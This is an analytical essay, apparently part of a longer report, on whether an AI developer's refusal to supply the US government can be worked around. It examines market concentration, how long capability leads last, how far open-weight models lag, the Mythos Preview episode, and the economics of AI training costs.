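The lowest figure comes from counting models. The 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, far more than the handful at the top of a capability ranking, and each counts equally. A company that releases ten minor models therefore gets ten times the share of a company that releases one outstanding model. The figure is good evidence that many organisations can train a large model, but weak evidence of how many could replace the best one.

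The OpenRouter figure measures actual use, but on only one platform. It excludes customers who buy directly from a developer, as the Pentagon does.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the HHI for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over roughly that period, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent. OpenAI's share alone still accounts for 1,156 of the 2,086 points. The study's main datasets cover model prices and characteristics, not sales, so these shares can't be checked directly against them.

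Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", but that label is out of date. It comes from the 2010 US merger guidelines, which classed a market as highly concentrated only above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for presuming a merger illegal from 2,500 to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and a market at 2,086 is highly concentrated by the Department of Justice's current standard. The Trump administration's antitrust agencies decided to keep the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

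The figure for countries is the least reliable, because it rests on only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would produce 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the figure to about 5,200. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68, and those two shares give an HHI of about 4,000. The rise since then may be real, but seven months of releases is too little data to tell.

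Concentration by country matters to a state that will buy only from its own companies or its allies'. If half the good models come from a rival power, the state has half as many suppliers to choose from as a worldwide count suggests. But none of the four figures reflects which developers would sell for a use that another developer has refused, and a market with twenty developers can have only one adequate supplier for that use.

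### What the test leaves out

A developer's willingness to supply the government can change overnight because of rivals' refusals, threats from the state or pressure from staff. Anyone running the test on 26 February might have left OpenAI off the list of willing suppliers, but it announced its agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

Estimating the chance that a developer is pivotal is therefore better than giving a yes or no. If there are two qualified rivals, each as likely to sell as not, a developer that refuses has a 25 per cent chance of being pivotal when the rivals decide independently, and 37.5 per cent when their decisions have a correlation of 0.5.

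Removing several developers at once is another way to allow for correlated refusals, but California's rule of three would be useless here, because if only three developers meet the standard, removing three always leaves none. It is better to remove developers that have a particular reason to act together. In February, for example, employees of Google and OpenAI jointly asked their companies to side with Anthropic, so one could remove those three and check whether Grok was good enough for the task.

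The test also does not measure how hard it would be for the state to coerce a pivotal developer.

The government and the developer also have reasons to disagree about the bar. During a negotiation, a government wants to appear to have alternatives, as Pete Hegseth did when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, while a developer wants its model to seem irreplaceable. If the government later wants to justify seizing control of the model, it has a reason to agree that the model is irreplaceable.

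Such disputes can be large even when the data are good. CAISO's market monitors projected about 500 uncompetitive hours for 2018, but CAISO later counted 55. Both used the same formula and removed the three largest suppliers. They differed mainly in which offers they counted as supply and how they measured demand. For a classified military task, outsiders would not know the demand, the required capability or, in many cases, which companies had agreed to sell.

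An analyst in that position can still run the test at several bars and report where the answer changes. For OpenAI, the answer changes between 157 and 158 in the April ranking. The two sides could then argue about whether the task needs a model that good, and the state could check by giving its own analysts the second-best model.

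## How large capability leads are and how long they last

A developer's refusal can constrain a government only until a willing rival has a model good enough for the same job. People who think one willing developer defeats any refusal expect a rival to reach that point in weeks or a few months. A company can hold a government to lasting terms only if its lead lasts longer than the government is willing to wait.

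Anthropic had no clear lead in general capability when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 155.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 154.6 and xAI's Grok 4.20 152.1. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scores are too close to tell apart. Anthropic's leverage came mostly from reaching the classified networks first, and its rivals could follow it there without building a better model.

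### The gap between the leading developers

By the start of August, Anthropic and OpenAI had moved well ahead of the other US developers. The table uses the score of each company's best released model on the index. It converts gaps in score into months using the top score's average rise of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model by 2 August 2026 | Score | Points behind the leader | Months behind at the average rate |
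|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | less than 1 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7 |

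For the Pentagon, which is unlikely to buy from a Chinese company, OpenAI's willingness to sell matters more than the number of developers. If Anthropic refused a use and OpenAI agreed to it, the Pentagon would lose about three weeks of progress. If both refused, its best remaining supplier would be about seven months behind, even with three US companies still willing to sell.

These gaps are rough estimates. The scores of the top two models each have a 90 per cent confidence interval about six points wide, so either could be ahead. Scores also change between editions of the index. An earlier table from Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro 2.7 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the later one puts them 7.1 points apart. At the average rate, OpenAI's estimated lead over Google grew from about two months to six without either company changing its model.

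Google's gap in August also partly reflects release timing, because its best model then was from February. It has released new models since. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, reported in November that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon. That index ranked OpenAI second after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so even a new flagship did not return OpenAI to first place.

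### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for nearly as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

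However, this count includes the times a company overtook itself, which don't give a state a new supplier. The release dates in the index show that OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes. In the other nine, the lead passed from one company to another, most recently when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Over that period, a company typically held the lead for about 11 weeks. OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the time, including three spells of roughly six to seven months each, while Google's two spells lasted 16 and 23 days.

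A company can stay in first place for months without being far ahead. During OpenAI's last long period in first place, from December 2025 to June 2026, its closest rival was between about one and six points behind. A government that OpenAI refused during those months could have found another model that was nearly as good for most purposes.

o1 also shows why the size of a lead in points is a poor guide to how long it will last. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it scored 7.5 points more than any other company's model, a lead equal to more than six months of progress at the average rate. DeepSeek came within three points of it in five weeks, and Google overtook it in 15. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rivals probably caught up quickly because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

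### How far behind open-weight models are

If no developer will sell, a state can fall back on an open-weight model. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from an estimate of three months in October 2025. At the usual rate of progress, the average gap of 8 points would equal closer to seven months, so four months may be optimistic for a state that needs to match the leader fully. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fits the four-month figure fairly well, as it came out in July, 19 weeks after the first model to score higher.

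Since 2023, a state using Chinese models, open or closed, would have been relying on models an average of seven months behind those of the United States. Epoch AI finds that the lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

The best evidence on cyber operations comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

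GLM-5.2 did less well on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence, where it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. AISI also warns that the narrowing gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap with the leading ones, so there was little point in debating who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos. Later tests of Kimi K3 make that look premature. British and American government testers found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide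 margin*.

### Why a small gap on an index can matter a great deal

Kimi K3 is less than four points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index. An average over many tests can hide a decisive lead in one of them, because a model that is much better than a rival at one task and slightly worse at several others gets about the same score.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are also less than four points apart on the general index, but GPT-5.5 failed about twice as often on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Fable 5 solved 88 per cent of those problems and GPT-5.5 about 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

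Small differences in reliability also grow when a task has many steps. Suppose an operation has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish 52 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent per step it will finish 19 per cent, and at 90 per cent only 3 per cent. Comparing the models on single steps would therefore understate the gap between the best and the worst, which is 8 points per step but 49 points over the whole operation.

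The Pentagon's reaction to Grok in February suggests that officials think about models this way. Grok was about three points behind Claude on the index, a lag of less than three months, but officials did not regard it as a full substitute. They may also have had doubts about xAI unrelated to capability.

Even a large gap in index scores may also matter little in practice. If both models can already do a job well enough, the state loses nothing by using the weaker one.

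### Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to a limited group of organisations. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI uses for testing, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and by May GPT-5.5 had done the same.

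Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models were equally good, since a success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly produce that result. The simulated network also had no defenders. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so on this test Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted weeks.

The general index does not reflect the episode because Epoch AI does not list Mythos Preview. OpenAI ranked first on the index during those 16 days, while US officials were trying to obtain a model from Anthropic.

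Some experts doubted that Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic implied. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he thought people were right to worry about its implications. There is some evidence that Mythos had a practical effect. Epoch AI reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, though other models may have found some of those flaws.

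### Why the government wanted Mythos

By mid-April the White House was negotiating with Anthropic over access for federal agencies. Officials said Mythos could help the Energy and Treasury departments, which are responsible for protecting the electricity grid and the financial system, find out which companies and local governments were open to attack. "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid," one official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models, because a department like Energy had no reason to care about the company's limits on military use. Another official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, but thought the government had a duty to evaluate every leading model.

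It was not known what the National Security Agency was using Mythos for. Most other organisations with access were looking for weaknesses in their own systems. One source told Axios that use of the model was also spreading within the Pentagon.

Access to Mythos did not closely match need. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, did not have the model in April, although the Commerce Department's testing centre reportedly did. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do. Axios notes that the agency had lost more than a third of its staff, though it was unclear whether this had slowed it down.

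The White House opposed wider private access to Mythos partly on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Anthropic denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, saying that "compute is not a constraint". Whether or not the shortage was real, officials had begun to act as if the government should have priority access to a private company's product.

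### What the lead bought

The lead made the White House more willing to listen to Anthropic. The White House had considered an executive order to remove Anthropic's products from the government entirely, according to Axios. After Mythos, it instead worked on ways around the Pentagon's blacklist. Tillipman attributed this to other agencies not wanting to be bound by "what was effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

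Anthropic's capability lead did not get the Pentagon to accept the two exclusions. Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic was run by an "ideological lunatic" who should not have sole say over what the military does. According to Freedom Bunker, Emil Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter for the whole government because of its particular ability to find and patch flaws. This let the government use the model while the Pentagon kept its position on Claude. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related activities. Anthropic's exclusion from the supply chain still stood in November.

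The civilian agencies wanted to defend networks, and Anthropic's condition barely restricted that (*c* in the earlier rule was close to zero), so even a small capability lead made the condition worth accepting. Agencies wanted the model enough to use it despite a blacklist, but none is known to have given up a use it wanted. The NSA's use of Mythos would be much more informative if the agency had wanted it for something Anthropic ruled out, but nothing public suggests that it did.

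### How long a refusal can delay a use

A refusal can delay a use by at most the time a willing supplier needs to catch up plus the time the state needs to switch. The state can shorten this delay by preparing its systems while it waits. If it can do all the preparation then, the delay is only the longer of the two times.

The next table adds the lags to two switching times, seven months and one month. The Pentagon needed roughly seven months to move its classified work off Claude. The one-month figure is an assumption for a state that already has several companies' models on its networks.

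| When the willing supplier catches up | Catch-up time | Longest delay if switching takes seven months | Longest delay if switching takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is already level | 0 | 7 months | 1 month |
| After the median time a model stays on top | 7 weeks | 8 to 9 months | 2 to 3 months |
| After the average open-weight lag | 4 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| After the open-weight lag in cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | 11 to 14 months | 5 to 8 months |
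| After a lead as long as GPT-4's | 12 months | 19 months | 13 months |

In 2026, switching contributed more to the delay than capability did in every case but the last. Switching delays are also the easiest for a state to remove, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun to do so by moving to several companies' models. Switching may take less than seven months for a new use, because there is no old system to replace.

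Rivals start catching up when the leading developer releases its model, not when it refuses a use. If they need four months to match the model and the developer refuses after three, the government has to wait one month for a comparable one. The rival that catches up also has to be willing to sell. In the August ranking, OpenAI was close enough to replace Anthropic almost immediately, but if OpenAI had insisted on the same exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to wait for Google, Meta or xAI.

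Some uses need only a fixed level of capability. Once a willing supplier has a model that can search a country's phone records well enough, the leader's refusal no longer prevents the search, even if the leader has since released a much better model. Other uses depend on being ahead of an opponent. An agency trying to break into networks that an adversary defends with the latest models may need the latest model itself. The leader's refusal then hurts the agency for as long as its own supplier stays behind, even if that supplier keeps matching the leader's older models. A short lead therefore makes a refusal much more effective when the government is competing with an opponent than when it needs help with a routine task.

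### What could make leads last longer

AI systems now do some of the work of developing their successors, and some people expect this to stretch the leader's advantage. That depends on which companies benefit. Suppose a follower is four months behind and each company's research speeds up in the same way when its models reach a given level. The follower then speeds up four months after the leader, so it stays four months behind, but the gap in capability grows. At 14 points a year, four months is worth about 5 points, and at 28 points a year it is worth about 9. If the leader refused to do a routine task for a government, the government would wait no longer than before for the follower's model to be able to do it. But a government that needed to keep up with an opponent would lose more by using the follower's model.

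The lag would grow if the leader's research sped up and its rival's did not. Suppose two companies start level, and the leader advances at 28 points a year while the other stays at 14. After six months the leader is 7 points ahead, and its rival needs another six months to reach the level the leader has already reached. The lag grows by another month for every month they continue at these speeds.

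Capability gaps showed some signs of widening in 2026. On the index, the spread among the four US developers the Pentagon had chosen in 2025 grew from about 4 points at the end of February to almost 9 by August. The average open-weight lag was also a month longer than in the previous autumn. Models can do long stretches of engineering unaided. In a test called MirrorCode, Epoch AI and the research group METR let models work for weeks on rebuilding real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56 per cent.

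None of this shows that automated research widened the gap. If faster research were compounding at the leading companies, the top score should have started to rise more steeply, but Epoch AI finds that it rose in a straight line from September 2024. The open-weight lag in cyber tasks also shrank while the general lag grew. Models also seem to lack the ability to learn from their mistakes, which researchers need. Epoch AI found little evidence of it when models played a complex board game repeatedly.

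A developer could also protect its lead by keeping its best models to itself. Competitors can train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they can query it. The Next Web reports that in April the White House's science office accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". But a company that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it, which it may need to pay for the next one, and a government that has never used the model loses nothing when the company refuses to supply it. Anthropic got around this with Mythos by briefing federal officials and giving selected organisations access.

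Secrecy also makes it harder to know who is ahead. A government that feels it has to accept a developer's terms may not realise that a willing rival is about to release an equally good model. In early April 2026, an official comparing Mythos with the models then on sale would have seen no comparable competitor, though GPT-5.5 was about two weeks from release. A government can ask other developers to let it test their unreleased models before it accepts a condition it dislikes, and those that want the contract have good reason to agree.

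## Whether rising development costs leave fewer developers or more

When a developer refuses a government, the number of alternatives depends on how many others can afford to keep up with the leaders. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, $60–100 million on GPT-4 in 2023 and roughly $500 million on GPT-4.5 in early 2025. A developer that refuses will be harder to replace if rising costs drive most others out of the market, and easier to replace if cheap imitation keeps bringing new ones in.

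### The case for a natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more can. The technical condition is that costs are subadditive, meaning that the cost C(Q) of producing a quantity Q is less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however two companies split Q into Q₁ and Q₂. Suppose training a model costs 10 and serving each unit of demand costs 1. One company can serve a market of 20 units for 30. Two companies with their own models would spend 40 in total, because each has to pay for training.

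AI seems to fit this description. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a large fixed cost for training a model, a smaller one for adapting it to each kind of work, and a low cost for each answer. The same model can write code, edit documents and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the training cost over many markets.

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue that data also favors established developers. A popular product collects more information from its users, which the developer can use to improve the model and attract more users. Newcomers pay more for data because websites that once gave their text away have begun to charge AI companies for it. Narechania and Sitaraman expect only one or a few models to emerge for many kinds of application. Large companies may also have an advantage in hiring. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer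 to work where they have the most computing power and the best colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

The market figures behind these arguments are now out of date. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together had 69 per cent of the market for generative AI. OpenAI's early lead did not turn into a monopoly. By September 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and by August 2026 Anthropic had narrowly overtaken OpenAI on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

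But the market may not always have several strong competitors, as it does today. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the early days of digital platforms, when many companies competed at a loss for years, each hoping to dominate. Eventually most could not bear the losses, and one or a few survived.

### The case that cheap rivals keep arriving

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. By their rough figures, OpenAI spent about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to serve its users, and earned more than $10 billion in revenue. A second company that trained an equally good model would raise the combined cost of training and serving by only a sixth.

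AI may still meet the definition of a natural monopoly. A developer can add capacity by copying its model onto more chips without training it again, so one company may remain cheaper than two however large the market becomes. But the extra cost of having a second company shrinks relative to the total as the market grows. In the earlier example, a second company raises the total cost by a third when demand is 20 units, but by less than 5 per cent when demand is 200.

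Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They note that each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a model nearly as good as the best can cost far less. Their leading example is DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024.

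They claim that a model as good as today's best is cheap to train six months later, but the rate they cite, a halving every eight months, does not support this. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million after six months and $350 million after a year. The cost would take almost three years to fall to $50 million. They compare DeepSeek's training cost with that of GPT-4, which was about 21 months older. The halving rate would have cut GPT-4's $100 million to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek did better than the trend, but it also had much longer than six months.

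Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published costs also leave out research, and that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. That helps a company that needs a model of that quality, but a developer trying to match the best model of 2026 still has to pay for its own research.

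The argument about user data has weakened more clearly. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Progress depends on good problems and reliable checks, which a company can build without millions of users. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical work, such as an electrician's, by guiding people through it.

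Customers' experience with a model can still protect an established developer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a business that adapts a developer's model for its own users. The business learns where the model fails and how to get the best from it, which makes that model cheaper to keep using than an unfamiliar one. A ministry that has used Claude for two years would have similar knowledge, so switching would cost it more even if every developer had equally good training data, unless it could apply most of that knowledge to another model.

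New companies have also repeatedly succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked third in the user-preference comparison that Korinek and Vipra use.

### Whether a follower is good enough for a state

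Goldstein and Salib ask whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. A competitor six months behind the leader makes that much harder, because most customers will not pay much more for a slightly better model. Those who will pay more have to do so only until the competitor catches up.

When a leading developer refuses a state, the state can't buy the better model at any price. It can use a model from a developer six months behind, which is adequate for routine work but perhaps never for operations against an opponent that uses the latest models.

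The state also has fewer followers to choose from than consumers do. Goldstein and Salib name three companies that regularly release freely available models close to the best, but two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba (with its Qwen models), are Chinese. The third is Meta. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published the parameters of its Llama models through 2025 but introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its parameters. The Pentagon can therefore use Muse Spark only if Meta agrees to supply it.

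A state can sometimes pay a willing follower to catch up sooner. The $350 million needed to match a billion-dollar model after a year is more than any of the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards, but it is small for a large defence ministry. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would achieve much, since private investment is already plentiful and companies are competing for scarce researchers. The state's money would help most if the follower already had a strong team and lacked only computing power. In that case, the state could reject any condition from the leader that it considered worse than paying for the follower to catch up.

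### How many developers a market can support

In a simple model associated with the economist John Sutton, companies sell identical products and each decides how much to sell. If there are N companies, each gets 1/N of the revenue and keeps 1/N of that as profit before paying its fixed cost. Each company therefore earns the market's revenue divided by N². Companies keep entering until this only just covers the fixed cost, so the number of companies is:

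N = √(market revenue ÷ fixed cost)

Suppose annual revenue is $100 billion and each developer has to spend $4 billion a year on training. The market can support five developers. If revenue triples and training costs rise fivefold, the number falls by about 23 per cent, to 3.9. In practice the market can then support only three, because each of four developers would earn $18.75 billion before training costs and have to spend $20 billion on training. If revenue and training costs grow at the same rate, the number stays at five.

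We cannot tell from rising training costs alone whether developers will leave the market. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought higher costs were quickly reducing the number of companies a market of a given size could support. But they also expected the market to grow, and considered it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

The result also depends on how hard companies compete on price. If two companies sell identical models and undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving customers, neither can recover its training cost. A second company that expects this will stay out. Korinek and Vipra reported that AI prices in 2024 were close to that level. Fierce price competition therefore benefits customers now but may eventually reduce the number of companies.

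Differences between products make room for more developers. Goldstein and Salib observe that some people prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and are happy to pay for both. A state may benefit less from this variety than other customers do. If it needs the model that is best at finding software flaws, a rival model that is better at mathematics may not help.

### When companies compete by spending more

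The simple model takes the fixed cost as given, as if every company needed a factory of the same size. Sutton's better-known argument is about endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, which companies choose to incur to make their products more attractive and cannot recover if they leave the market. In a bigger market, a company gains more by improving its product, so it spends more, and its rivals have to match it or lose customers. The fixed cost therefore grows with the market, so a bigger market may not hold more companies.

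The next table applies the formula to three cases, with invented figures in billions of dollars a year.

| Market revenue | Developers if each spends $4 billion | Developers if each spends 4% of market revenue | Developers if that share rises from 4% to 6.25% to 11.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 400 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

Competition on quality drives AI developers' spending more than any fixed cost that all of them must meet. The cost of training a model of a given quality has been falling quickly. But the cost of training the best model has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, according to research cited in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. Leading developers spend more because they expect the extra computing power to give them a better model than their rivals have.

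*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how far the computing power used to train a model explains its performance. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and measures performance by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of computing power from the effects of industry-wide technical progress, each developer's own methods and features of individual models. For the best-performing models, computing power accounted for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

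They estimate that a model that scores 85 per cent would score only about 71 per cent, and give wrong answers nearly twice as often, if its developer had a tenth of the computing power and nothing else changed. Industry-wide progress reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, close to the rate Goldstein and Salib cite. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, making up for a tenfold disadvantage takes more than two years.

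Proprietary techniques give frontier developers less of an advantage than the wide differences between developers might suggest. Some developers use computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others, but the largest differences are among small models. Two models trained by the same company can also differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. A government therefore cannot assume that a rich competitor will match the leader just by buying as many chips.

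The study probably overstates how much the best models depended on computing power. Its comparison over time starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much stronger GPT-4, so its figure of 5,000-fold growth in the computing power behind the best models is too high. The figures for several private models are estimates by outsiders, but the result holds when Mertens and colleagues leave those models out.

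They also excluded ten reasoning models, because their data did not include the computing power those models use when answering. When they included these models, computing power mattered less at the top but was still the largest influence. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the exact percentage is a poor guide to 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's, and argues that large training runs no longer protect the leaders. But developers also need computing power for reinforcement learning and for experiments to develop new methods, and the leaders' total spending has kept growing.

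### What the leaders are spending

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, provides good evidence on a leading developer's finances. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, to $16.3 billion.

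The formula would give room for almost twice as many developers if all of that spending were a fixed cost and the whole market had grown as fast as Anthropic. But the computing bill includes the cost of serving customers, which grows with sales, and Anthropic may have taken some of its new business from rivals. The figures still show that revenue can grow faster than spending, even when spending rises very fast. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter, though it had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

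Spending may grow faster in the future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is almost 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth. He also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares in November. Very few new companies could raise that much.

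Other large companies are also raising money on this scale. Meta was aiming to sell up to $95 billion of new shares in the autumn, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). But investors had begun to doubt that such spending would pay off quickly, and AI shares had fallen around the world. If raising money becomes harder, developers with little AI revenue and no other profitable business will probably have to cut back first.

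### The very top

Only a few companies will probably be able to stay at the frontier. The cost of the best models rises with what the leaders are willing to spend, so a growing market doesn't necessarily make room for more companies there. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta were the five US companies at the top of Korinek and Vipra's September 2024 ranking. They were still the leading US developers in August 2026, but only Anthropic and OpenAI were close to the frontier.

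Whether one company's refusal constrains the government therefore still depends on the other company, however much a third would have to spend to catch up. Rising costs help the two companies only if both insist on the same condition, and in that case the costs also give the state more reason to coerce them.

Large spending commitments can also weaken a company that refuses a government. Anthropic can easily do without a $200 million Pentagon contract, but it has to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. A government threat to its commercial sales would therefore put more pressure on it than on a company with fewer fixed bills. Anthropic's large cash reserve would help it hold out for a while.

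The leaders' advantage could also shrink if they slow down. Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow the development of advanced models, but Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do so alone. If one leader delayed a model for three months while its rivals kept improving at the usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, its lead would shrink by 3.5 points. If all the leaders delayed while the followers did not, Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to make a refusal last.

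### The group a few months behind

Staying a few months behind is much cheaper than leading. In August, Google, Meta and xAI were about seven months behind the best model. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months and the leader's training bill grows by 2.4 times a year, matching the leader's model from seven months ago costs about a third of what the leader now spends on training. This rough calculation leaves out research costs and assumes the follower is as efficient as the leader.

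Some of these companies can also keep going when their models lose money. Google and Meta can pay for AI research from advertising, and xAI has SpaceX's backing. In Sutton's formula, a developer that cannot cover its costs from AI sales leaves the market, but owners with other income may keep funding one for years because they want their own model or hope to catch up.

Independent companies are more exposed to rising costs. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important factor in all three deals. The deals reduced the number of independent companies a government could approach, even though the researchers went on working in AI.

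Several developers remain in this group, including Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, and nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests the group is about to disappear. The Pentagon will probably find at least one willing supplier in it, so a US developer's refusal will rarely stop a use that a slightly older model can handle.

If investors' doubts forced some followers out of the market, refusals would become more effective only once no willing and adequate supplier remained. With three followers, for example, the loss of the third would matter little to a state that planned to buy from the first.

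### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models benefit most from falling costs. Mertens and colleagues found that the computing power needed for the smallest model to reach a modest score on their test fell by a factor of 50 over their sample among major developers, and by a factor of about 8,000 when they included small developers. A company content to match an older model can therefore enter the market for far less than the leaders spend, and many do. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone.

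Most of those models give a state no extra protection against refusals. For each use, it needs to download only one model that is good enough, and having many weaker models does not make up for lacking one.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that open models do little to reduce concentration, because most businesses still need a large cloud company to run them at scale. A state with its own data centres has less need of one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls open weights the best way for a government to keep control of its AI, but that control covers only the model the government already has, and it still depends on someone to publish the next one.

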